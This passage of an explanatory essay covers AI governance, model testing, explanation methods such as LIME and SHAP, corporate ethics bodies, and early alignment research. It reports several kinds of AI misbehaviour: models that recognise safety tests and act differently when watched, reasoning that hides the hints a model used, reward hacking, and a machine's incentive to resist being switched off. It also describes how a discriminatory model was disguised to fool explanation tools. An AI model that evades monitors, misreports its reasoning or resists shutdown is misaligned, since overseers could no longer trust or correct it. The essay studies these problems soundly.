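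The rule of thumb doesn't account for sample size. With ten bins and only 100 applications a month, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09, so a small lender would get frequent false alarms. The index also can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one. An advertising campaign may raise the index by bringing in younger applicants, even though the model scores them accurately. In a recession, the same sort of people may apply as before, with the same incomes and debts, but default twice as often, and the index would stay near zero even though the model had become badly wrong.

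For that reason the bank still needs back-testing. Breck and colleagues suggested a similar comparison of predictions with results for each slice of the data. The comparison is easy when results arrive within seconds, as with clicks on an advertisement, but slow for loans.

An alarm is useful only if someone has to respond to it. In the example, an analyst who sees an index of 0.17 should check for a broken data feed, then find out who the new applicants are and whether they are missing early payments. Meanwhile, the bank could send applicants under 35 to its underwriters or lower the risk threshold. McKinsey suggested agreeing on such limits in advance, including caps on exposure and values that trigger a manual review. The bank may eventually need to retrain the model. Rolling back to the previous model would probably not help, because it learned from even older applicants.

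### Records that let someone else check

A test result is hard to check if nobody recorded which data the testers used or what the model was for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows an idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform and under what conditions. It proposes a similar sheet for each dataset, stating who created it and why, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and which uses would be unsuitable. For the loan data, the most valuable entry might be that the records contain no outcomes for refused applicants.

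*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar record of a page or two for a trained model. It gives the intended uses, the uses to avoid, the test data and the results for different groups. A card for the model in the fairness example would show the approval rates of 45% and 24% side by side, along with the equal true-positive rates. A reader could then see which kind of fairness the bank had chosen. But the developers fill in the card themselves, and a complete card can still be wrong.

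*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) made these records part of a five-stage internal audit that a company would carry out before launch. In the first stage, scoping, the auditors compare the proposed use with the company's stated principles and ask whom it could harm. In the second, mapping, they identify the people involved and the ways the system could fail. In the third, they collect the documents, including datasheets and model cards, and in the fourth they run their own tests, concentrating on the failures they judged most serious. In the last stage, reflection, they weigh the remaining risks with the developers and write a plan for reducing them, though the company may decide not to launch.

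An internal audit goes further than a model card because someone other than the developer examines the evidence and first asks whether the system should exist. Raji and colleagues illustrated the process with hypothetical cases, so their paper explains how to run an audit but doesn't show that audits catch more faults. The auditors would also work for the company whose launch they might delay.

### What the tests took for granted

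Nearly all these tests rely on someone having written the goal down. Sokalski and colleagues wanted the intended purpose "clearly defined" at the design stage, which is feasible for the loan model. But "repays within two years" is a proxy for what the bank wants, since a borrower can repay and still be unprofitable. Breck and colleagues addressed part of this problem by advising teams to release a deliberately worse model to a few users and check whether business results got worse too. An open-ended assistant has no single outcome to compare in this way.

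The tests also assume that the test data resemble the cases the model will handle. Loan records don't fully meet this assumption, which seriously limits fairness testing. The bank knows whom it approved and how many of them repaid, so it can measure demographic parity and predictive parity. It cannot directly measure equal opportunity or equal odds, because it does not know which refused applicants would have repaid. A real bank could only estimate the 80% and 10% in the example. It could learn more by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects, but this is expensive when a default costs $9,000.

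Finally, the tests assume that a system behaves the same way under test as in use. The loan model is a fixed formula, so it gives the same application the same score whether or not it is being audited, as long as the same code prepares its inputs.

That assumption is much less safe for the newest language models and agents. Developers now often use one AI model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some of them faster than they had expected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests such systems before release, published an overview, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), alongside the paper on 2 December.

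A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored. In one test before release, a model considered in nearly every run whether it was being evaluated. Such a model may still behave the same way after the test, but testers can't conclude this simply from how it behaved during the test. According to the same report, AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often recognise a test, according to a short news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent details in the test environment can reveal that it is a test.

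The older tests are still useful for predictive models. The best place to start is still accuracy on recent loans that the model has not seen, broken down by group, and a simple challenger model takes little effort to build. Canary releases and rollbacks work as well for a loan model as they did in 2017. Drift measures are useful if the bank also tracks repayments, and fairness measures are useful once it has decided which one it is willing to fail. If the bank puts the loan model inside an agent, it can keep all these tests for the model, but it will need separate tests for the agent, using loan applications that the agent cannot easily tell from real ones.

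## Did explaining a decision give control over it?

A bank can test how often its loan model is wrong, but a refused applicant or an anxious director usually wants to know why the model turned down one particular person. The enterprise literature expected a great deal from such explanations. Sokalski and colleagues wrote that AI would deliver its enormous benefits in full only when algorithms could be explained to anyone in simple language. PwC reported that 84% of chief executives thought AI-based decisions had to be explainable to be trusted, and it wanted people to be able to look "under the hood" of a model.

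Trust is an odd goal, because people can trust a bad model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the most popular explanation methods and cited earlier research in which explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations. That may suit the company making the recommendations, but it doesn't give people control. An explanation does that only if they can use it, for example to find a fault in the model, justify or contest a decision, or predict what the model will do in new cases. PwC recognised that regulators, data scientists, business sponsors and consumers would need different explanations, but did not examine whether the available methods could supply them.

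### How LIME and Shapley values work

A bank can read the weights in a logistic regression directly, but a random forest, with its many decision trees, has no comparable list. Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and Sokalski and colleagues recommended it by name. It fits a simple model around one decision:

1. Take the refused application and make several thousand altered copies, with more debt, say, or fewer years in the current job.
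2. Run the bank's model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that closely resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple linear formula to those scores, using only a handful of attributes.
5. Present the weights in that formula as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the bank's model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is the weight given to that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for making g complicated.

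The explanation holds only for cases close to the applicant's. Suppose the bank tries LIME on its own logistic formula, in which years in the current job have a weight of −0.1. LIME would estimate that an extra year lowers the risk by about one percentage point for someone with p = 0.12 and by about 2.5 points for someone with p = 0.50. Both answers are right, but neither describes the whole model. LIME also draws its copies at random, so the explanation is an estimate, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook its uncertainty.

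Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's score among its inputs, and called the method SHAP. Suppose a loan model gives risk scores out of 100, feature A is a large debt and feature B is a new job. An applicant with neither feature scores 50. With A alone the score is 60, with B alone it is 55, and with both it is 75. The credit each feature gets depends on which one the software adds first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

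| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 15 |
| B, then A | 20 | 5 |
| Average | 15 | 10 |

The credits add up to 25, the difference between 50 and 75. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only credits of this additive kind that always match the score, are zero for a missing feature, and never fall when a feature's effect on the model grows. Ten features can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so the software usually has to approximate the values.

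SHAP also has to define "without A", since most models can't run with a missing value. It fills the gap with values from other applicants, often assuming that the features are independent. The model may therefore score combinations of features that rarely occur, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage.

The applicant learns that the debt counted for more than the new job, but the credits are a poor guide to what to do next. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores above 58. Paying off the debt would lower the applicant's score from 75 to 55, and the bank would approve the loan. But subtracting the debt's credit of 15 from 75 gives 60, which could wrongly suggest to the applicant that the bank would still refuse. The estimate is off because the debt and the new job together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits that extra risk between them. A manager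 reading the same credits learns which inputs raised this score, but not whether the debt figure is correct or whether the model is right to penalise a new job.

### Finding faults

The best evidence for explanations is that they help people find a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with the parts of each picture that LIME picked out. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

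This is a large effect, though the fault was easy to see once LIME had highlighted it. The food manufacturer's forecasting error would probably have been easy to see too, because "actual demand" would have topped any list of important inputs.

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted people's incomes and one of two tools for explaining it. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise, and participants found 2.5 of them on average. For one problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The charts showed a strange spike at 38. One participant wasn't sure why 38 should matter so much but decided that it "makes sense", and only four of the 11 noticed the problem.

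Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They showed some respondents charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as everyone else did. Only 18.3% of all respondents rated its readiness as low.

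Neither part of the research included a group without any tool, so it does not show that explanations made people worse at finding faults. It does show that people given a chart still need to read it with suspicion. Companies seem to have used explanations mostly to find faults. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that organisations often kept explanations for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users.

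### Justifying and contesting a decision

A bank that wants to justify a refusal has a motive to give an innocent explanation, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how it could fake one. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered applications, which often look unlike real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish altered applications from real ones, then built a model that discriminated against real applicants but used a harmless rule whenever the detector flagged an application as altered.

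They tested this on German credit records, starting with a model that judged applicants only by their sex. Once the model was disguised, LIME ranked loan payments as a share of income as the most important factor for 91% of test applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise hid the role of sex in 85% of cases, but the disguised model made the same decisions as the original sexist model only 80% of the time.

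An honest bank would not build such a model, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary explanations mislead. But it gives regulators a strong reason not to accept an explanation as proof of fairness. Comparing approval rates for men and women among real applicants would have exposed the LIME version immediately, because the model still discriminates against them as much as it did before it was disguised.

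Explanations can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that a separate explanation must sometimes differ from the model, since otherwise it could replace the model. The explanation can also predict the model's answers well from inputs the model does not use. Rudin accused ProPublica of being misled in this way. Its reporters had fitted a formula containing race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, when COMPAS might use only age, criminal history and other facts correlated with race. This objection seems fair, but it does not affect ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates, which came directly from comparing the scores with the arrests.

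For an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, a counterfactual explanation is usually more helpful than a list of how much credit each factor received. Rudin's example is a letter telling the applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan. Such a letter addresses the complaint in McKinsey Quarterly that people are left with no idea how to reverse a decision. However, the smallest change on paper may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, and the letter doesn't show whether the bank had its facts right. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. To get an error corrected, a defendant needs to see the inputs and be able to complain to someone who can change the result. Ribeiro, Slack, Kaur and their colleagues did not test whether explanations help people win appeals, so the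 case for using them this way rests mainly on common sense.

### Choosing a model that people can read

Rudin proposed using interpretable models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An interpretable model has a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. One of Rudin's examples predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. This model was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data.

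Rudin called it a myth that companies must give up accuracy to get interpretability. The COMPAS comparison supports this less than it seems to, because COMPAS was mediocre. It was also not built with machine learning, and Rudin thought it would be quite readable if its owner published it. Kaur and colleagues offer a fairer comparison. One of their two tools displayed a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can inspect each curve. That model was 90.7% accurate on the income data, compared with 90.4% for the more complex model that SHAP explained.

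McKinsey Quarterly described a large bank that followed a similar policy. The bank wanted to see how a model reached its decisions about customers, so it banned types of model that were too complex and opaque. This did reduce predictive power somewhat, at an economic cost that McKinsey did not quantify. But staff had more confidence in the decisions and could check the data and the models for bias more easily.

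The disagreement is partly about effort. Rudin conceded that good interpretable models take skill and computing time to build, and McKinsey did not say how hard the bank's developers had tried. Even a small loss of accuracy can be expensive. On the loan model's earlier figures, 50 extra defaults cost the bank $500,000. Rudin's more modest proposal would at least reveal such costs by requiring any organisation introducing an opaque model to report how accurate an interpretable one was.

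For a loan model built on tidy records, Rudin has the stronger argument. The bank in McKinsey's example also gained more control than an explanation could have given it, because it decided which models could make decisions at all. But people still have to read a model's charts critically. In Kaur's survey, people understood the additive model's charts better than SHAP's, yet the participant who thought the spike at 38 made sense was looking at the additive model.

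### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model can explain its own answer in the simple language that KPMG wanted, but the explanation can sound reasonable without reflecting how the model reached that answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes this as the difference between a *plausible* explanation and a *faithful* one.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned using them. According to the researchers' summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), the rate was often below 10% for a plain correct hint but above 80% for one given as an equation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025)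 found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, though not entirely.

Newer models fall for such tricks less often, which makes the tests less informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles of patients, employees and others, changed one or two details, and had five other models predict the new answers with and without the explanation. They measured the gain as

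(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so an improvement from 80% to 84% would be a gain of 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from the model itself also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about its own workings that an outsider lacks. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical and considers real introspection unlikely.

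Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations also helped people predict a model's behavior, though their study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the much older GPT-4 and simple yes-or-no questions. Decent evidence therefore supports using explanations for prediction, but the failures are worrying. In Mayne's tests, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

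For someone contesting a refusal, the results are mixed. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, and to say what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the "missing" fact. Rastogi also tried adding facts that really were missing, but in two of the three test designs, this didn't change the choice clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence. Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits would change their own predictions, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

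A bank that uses a language model to assess loans can run this kind of test itself. If the refusal letter cites a debt as the reason, the bank can lower the debt, resubmit the application several times and see whether the decision changes. The bank should not send the letter if the decision stays the same.

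## Who was accountable, and did companies follow the advice?

A bank may keep sending refusal letters that it knows give false reasons, unless somebody has the authority to stop it. Sokalski and colleagues wanted companies to settle who was accountable for their AI, "down to each individual model", but found that few had solid arrangements for this. Some had created an AI council, while others had left the matter to the chief technology or information officer.

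### The recommended chain of command

The advice usually started with a named owner for each model, who in the loan example is the head of consumer lending, and then added a committee. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Hoster, Riddell and Smith-Bingham of the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh & McLennan, has one of the fuller descriptions. The committee would be independent of the developers, have the board's backing, and draw its members from risk management, IT, public affairs, legal, compliance, audit and human resources. To support it, the company would keep a catalogue of its AI systems, including those it bought, and a register of what could go wrong with them. The company would also have written policies on who approves what, from the first idea to the system's retirement.

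The McKinsey consultants Burkhardt, Hohn and Wigley (2019), in *Leading your organization to responsible AI*, put more of the burden on the chief executive. They wanted the chief executive to explain how the company's values apply to AI, steer the choice of a fairness measure, and say what should give way when accuracy conflicts with transparency. This makes sense, because a data scientist who picks one definition of fairness over another is making a decision for the whole company. One European financial company that examined its values in this way decided that AI should never advise financially vulnerable or recently bereaved customers without a person involved. Another institution found a way to spot likely mental health problems from customers' digital behaviour, but left it out of the final system because customers might object.

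Large companies, especially banks, often fit these people into the three lines model, which comes from internal auditing. The first line runs the system and owns its risks. The second line, which includes risk managers and compliance staff, sets rules and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two. A board risk committee sits above them and decides how much risk the company will accept. SR 11-7 split the work between model owners, validators and auditors in much the same way.

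### Who can block a release?

Suppose the bank has retrained its loan model, and the head of consumer lending wants to launch the new version on Monday. It should add $2 million a year to profits, but it would approve only 24% of seasonal workers, compared with 40% under the old one. The validators find that 36 of the 300 seasonal workers in the test data defaulted, or 12%. With so few loans, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 16%, a range that includes the bank's 10% threshold.

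| Who | What they do about it | Can they block the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of consumer lending (first line) | Weighs the extra profit against likely complaints | Yes, but has the most to gain from launching |
| Validators (second line) | Report that the evidence on seasonal workers is thin | Often yes in a bank, where they may also limit the model's use; elsewhere it depends on company policy |
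| Compliance staff (second line) | Look for a breach of the law and, let's say, find no clear one | Only if they find one |
| AI council | Discusses whether the bank should treat seasonal workers this way | Only if its written terms say so |
| Chief executive | Settles the dispute if somebody takes it that far | Yes |
| Board risk committee | Sets overall limits on risk | Yes, but it seldom hears about a single model |
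| Internal audit (third line) | Checks later whether everyone followed the procedure | Usually not |

The council is where somebody is most likely to speak up for the seasonal workers, but its powers are also the least clear. Hoster and colleagues wanted their committee to ensure that the company's AI was in line with its values, but didn't say whether the committee could refuse a release. If the council can only advise, the head of lending can launch on Monday against its advice. The auditors will later report nothing wrong, because the bank consulted its council as the procedure required.

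Burt and colleagues had seen part of this problem in 2018, when they asked whether auditors had enough authority to pull a risky model. Giving auditors that authority would help, but auditors who decide on launches become partly responsible for them, and so are less independent when they check the results. It's probably simpler to let the validators or the council stop a release, and to require the chief executive to put any decision to overrule them in writing.

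### Google's reviewers

Google set up a chain of this sort in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It published AI principles that June. By December, according to its blog, it had three groups of reviewers. A "responsible innovation team" made the initial assessments, senior experts gave technical advice, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases.

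Google's reviewers had some power. Nextgov's *Google Created a ‘Responsible Innovation Team’* (2018) reports that the company had made more than 100 assessments, and that one result was a temporary hold on releasing facial recognition technology. According to Google's *AI Principles review process*, the reviewers decide whether the company should pursue an application, but executives make the decisions that might affect several products. Each decision can become a precedent for later ones.

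But the reviewers could only block projects that reached them. Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, was one of Google's most contentious projects, yet Business Insider reported that it was not among the 100 or so projects and had not gone through the new process. A later Google post, *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, says that a team "can request" a review before a launch, which sounds voluntary, although the reviewers also looked at new research papers and product ideas as they arose.

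Executives could also reorganise the reviewers. The news report *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* describes how Google divided its responsible innovation team. The team had sometimes blocked ideas that it thought breached the principles, and had stopped the release of AI image generators.

### The outside council that lasted about a week

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders, including a philosopher, a former diplomat and several AI researchers. According to the announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council would meet four times that year and offer "diverse perspectives" on difficult subjects such as facial recognition, but the announcement gave it no power over any product.

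One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, partly because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google closed the whole council, saying it "can't function as we wanted".

Bryson (2019), an AI researcher on the council, argued that its members could have told Google things it didn't know, and would have said exactly what they thought. But when MIT Technology Review asked a dozen or so experts what had gone wrong, in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, several were more worried about the council's powers than about its membership. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said that such a group needs authority to reject projects. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could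 influence products that change so quickly. Vox's Kelsey Piper, quoted by AI Business, called a seat on the council an "unpaid, toothless position".

The staff who signed the petition had no formal authority either, yet they had more effect on Google that spring than the council did. They influenced an appointment, but no product changed as a result.

### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had helped write the papers on datasheets, model cards and internal audits. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

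Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* says that after "a prominent researcher left" (almost certainly Gebru), the company made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent and appointed specialists to look at certain sensitive departures. Neither change gave researchers a say over products.

The dispute is a reminder that the internal auditors proposed by Gebru and her co-authors would depend on their employer for their jobs and for permission to publish. Because the dispute was about a publication, it is not direct evidence of who could stop a release.

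### Microsoft's committee and its rulebook

Microsoft's Aether committee, founded in 2017, advised the company's leaders on difficult questions about AI. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped run the committee, said the company had given up significant sales on its advice, GeekWire reported in April 2018. He did not name the customers, so outsiders could not check his claim. If his account is right, Aether shows that a purely advisory body can change what a company does when its leaders are willing to lose money.

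In 2019 Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI, which reviews sensitive uses and writes company-wide rules. Those rules, the Responsible AI Standard, require teams to assess a system's likely effects on people. When Microsoft published the second version in June 2022, it also announced that it would withdraw features of its face-analysis service that were supposed to infer people's emotions, age or gender. Microsoft had applied an internal rule to a product already on sale, which is stronger evidence of authority than anything Google's outside council produced. But it had sold emotion detection for years, and existing customers could keep using it for another year.

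The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its "ethics and society" team, which helped product designers apply the principles. Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules.

### Eighty-four sets of principles

Google and Microsoft had plenty of company in publishing principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for ethical guidelines on AI and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half:

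| Principle | Documents, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

These numbers overstate how much the documents agreed. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents rarely defined responsibility and variously assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. A few disagreed about whether an AI system could be accountable. It was also unclear who should enforce the principles. In the dispute over seasonal workers, a principle of "responsibility" is useless until somebody decides who is responsible.

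Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why principles had worked better in medicine than in AI. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, and licensing bodies and courts that can punish misconduct, including by ending a doctor's right to practise. AI developers had little of this, and a software engineer expelled from a professional association could keep working.

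Mittelstadt also cited research on professional codes in general. A meta-analysis of many studies found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. These studies were not about AI principles, but it is hard to think of a reason why AI principles would do better.

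The comparison with medicine is a little unfair to companies because, as Mittelstadt acknowledged, medical ethics did not prevent some terrible abuses. At banks, the people who validate loan models don't need a licence either, but examiners can ask why nobody listened to the validators. Most other companies using AI in 2019 had no such examiner, though the threat of losing a certificate can now put some outside pressure on them.

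### What the people doing the work said

Researchers in two studies asked the staff responsible for this work how much they could do. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, drew on their own observations of the industry and on interviews with 17 people, most of them team leaders, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. They called these people "ethics owners", because in corporate language a person "owns" the work they are responsible for. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, 21 of them in the United States.

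Responsible-AI work often had little support. In Rakova's study, 14 of the 26 participants worked on it alone, and 11 did it in their own time on top of their official jobs. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or the law. One data scientist had seen ethical problems, but said senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny. Some participants described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020.

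Companies paid and promoted employees for revenue, launches and clicks, and the ethics owners struggled to get any measure of ethics into annual reviews. A senior leader told Metcalf and colleagues that a review process had to add value, or people would skip it "because they don't have to". An executive worried that following rules that didn't yet exist would put the company at a disadvantage.

Metcalf and colleagues argued that ethics owners worked within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that its talented people are the best judges of a problem, that technology can solve it, and that the market will reward the best solution. As a result, they tended to produce checklists and software tools. These suit engineers, but a completed checklist can give the impression that somebody has dealt with ethics. Both are also poor ways to decide whether a product should exist.

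Rakova and colleagues presented an early version of their findings to 13 small groups in a workshop at a machine learning conference. Several groups thought a company should first ask whether an AI system was appropriate, and stop work if it wasn't. They wanted many people, from employees with whistleblower protection to board members, to have some veto power, and they did not want other considerations to override a decision to stop. Few companies would accept a veto that broad, but the proposal shows that people who cared about the subject thought the power to stop a system was missing.

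Both studies relied on what people in these jobs said about their own work, and people in most jobs would like more authority. The researchers did not interview the managers who had turned these workers down or check what happened to the products. Rakova and colleagues also recruited some participants through others' recommendations, so their numbers describe the 26 people interviewed, not the industry. Still, the two studies agree closely.

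### Was it ethics washing?

Critics accuse a company of "ethics washing" when it advertises its principles and committees but changes little else. Mittelstadt found it hard to dismiss the view that many industry initiatives were "virtue signalling" intended to delay regulation, because companies' promises to regulate themselves give politicians a reason to hold back. An engineer admitted to Metcalf and colleagues that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

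Many people inside the companies disagreed, or at least thought the structures were worth having. One told Metcalf and colleagues that the process had flaws, "but you know, at least it's something". An ethics owner at a business software company had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic clients. In several of Rakova's cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to go into use, and the company created a full-time team only afterwards. Others brought up the company's reputation in meetings, asking, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" An employee with a question like that is more likely to get an answer if a committee exists and has to give one.

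The critics' charge fits Google's outside council much better than its internal reviewers. The council offered publicity and had no power, while the reviewers held back products that Google could have sold. A company's motives for creating a committee are a poor guide to whether it works, because the members may take the job seriously even if the company set it up for appearances.

Looking at decisions would be better, but companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues pointed out. This hides the committees' successes and failures and keeps other companies from learning from them. To answer its critics, a company could publish how many releases its reviewers stopped or changed in a year and how often executives overruled them. Bank regulators suggested much the same test for validators in 2011.

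### How many companies have these structures now?

Later surveys suggest that responsibility for AI has passed to more senior people in some companies. For *The state of AI*, published in March 2025, McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024. Among those whose organisations used AI, 28% said that the chief executive oversaw its governance, and 17% said that the board did. McKinsey sells advice on the subject, and one employee's answer may not describe a large company reliably, but the sample is far larger than those of the 2019 polls.

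The survey did look at one outcome, the profits that respondents attributed to generative AI. McKinsey found that oversight by the chief executive was among the factors most strongly correlated with those profits. This doesn't show that the oversight caused the profits or that fewer customers were harmed. A company would also count as overseen by its chief executive whether that person approved everything the head of lending sent up or had stopped a launch.

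## How much did it share with technical alignment research?

Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and to keep them correctable. From 2016 onwards, some researchers studied machines that might not stay off after people decided to stop them, whereas a chief executive who cancels the launch of a loan model can count on it staying cancelled. Much of the alignment research came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley. It usually dealt with agents that learn by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and favouring the ones that earn the most reward.

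### A cleaning robot and five problems

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the field much of its vocabulary. They wrote about accidents, in which a designer has a goal in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Their running example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nobody told it that vases matter.
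- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: people can't afford to inspect every room in detail, so the robot learns from cheaper signals, such as whether the floor looks clean.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that worked in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

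Side effects and reward hacking come from giving a robot the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the designers know what they want but can't check often enough whether the robot is doing it. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is fine. The trouble in safe exploration comes from how the robot learns, and in distributional shift from what it has learned from.

Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent machines often became needlessly speculative, and wanted problems that people could study with existing methods. An auditor would recognise some of their remedies. One was to cap the reward an agent can earn. A year later, PwC similarly suggested capping the size of a trade. Another was a "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. Developers stop the agent if it exploits the weakness. Amodei and colleagues warned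 that a capable agent might recognise the trip wire and misbehave elsewhere.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a DeepMind paper, turned several of these problems into small computer games. The agent could see its reward, but not a second score that measured the behaviour the researchers wanted. The paper called it a specification problem when the reward and the hidden score differed, and a robustness problem when they matched but the agent still failed. For a lender, the reward might be repayment on time, while the hidden score also counted whether borrowers had skipped their rent to pay.

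In 2018 DeepMind's safety team added assurance to specification and robustness as a category of AI safety. Assurance covers monitoring and controlling a system while it runs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later explained the three categories to policymakers and described assurance as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system.

### When would a machine let someone switch it off?

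A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He was replying to the argument that a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to protect itself.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, made this argument precise. In its model, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to stop it.

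Suppose a bank's agent is considering moving a customer's debt to a new loan. It estimates a 90% chance that the customer gains $1,000 and a 10% chance that the customer loses $5,000. Acting at once is worth $900 − $500 = $400 to the customer on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the agent waits, and an officer who is always right stops only the harmful moves, the customer gets the $900 without the $500 loss. An agent whose sole aim is to benefit the customer therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. In general, if U is the value of the action to the human, the advantage of waiting is

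Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the agent thinks possible. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action might turn out either good or bad.

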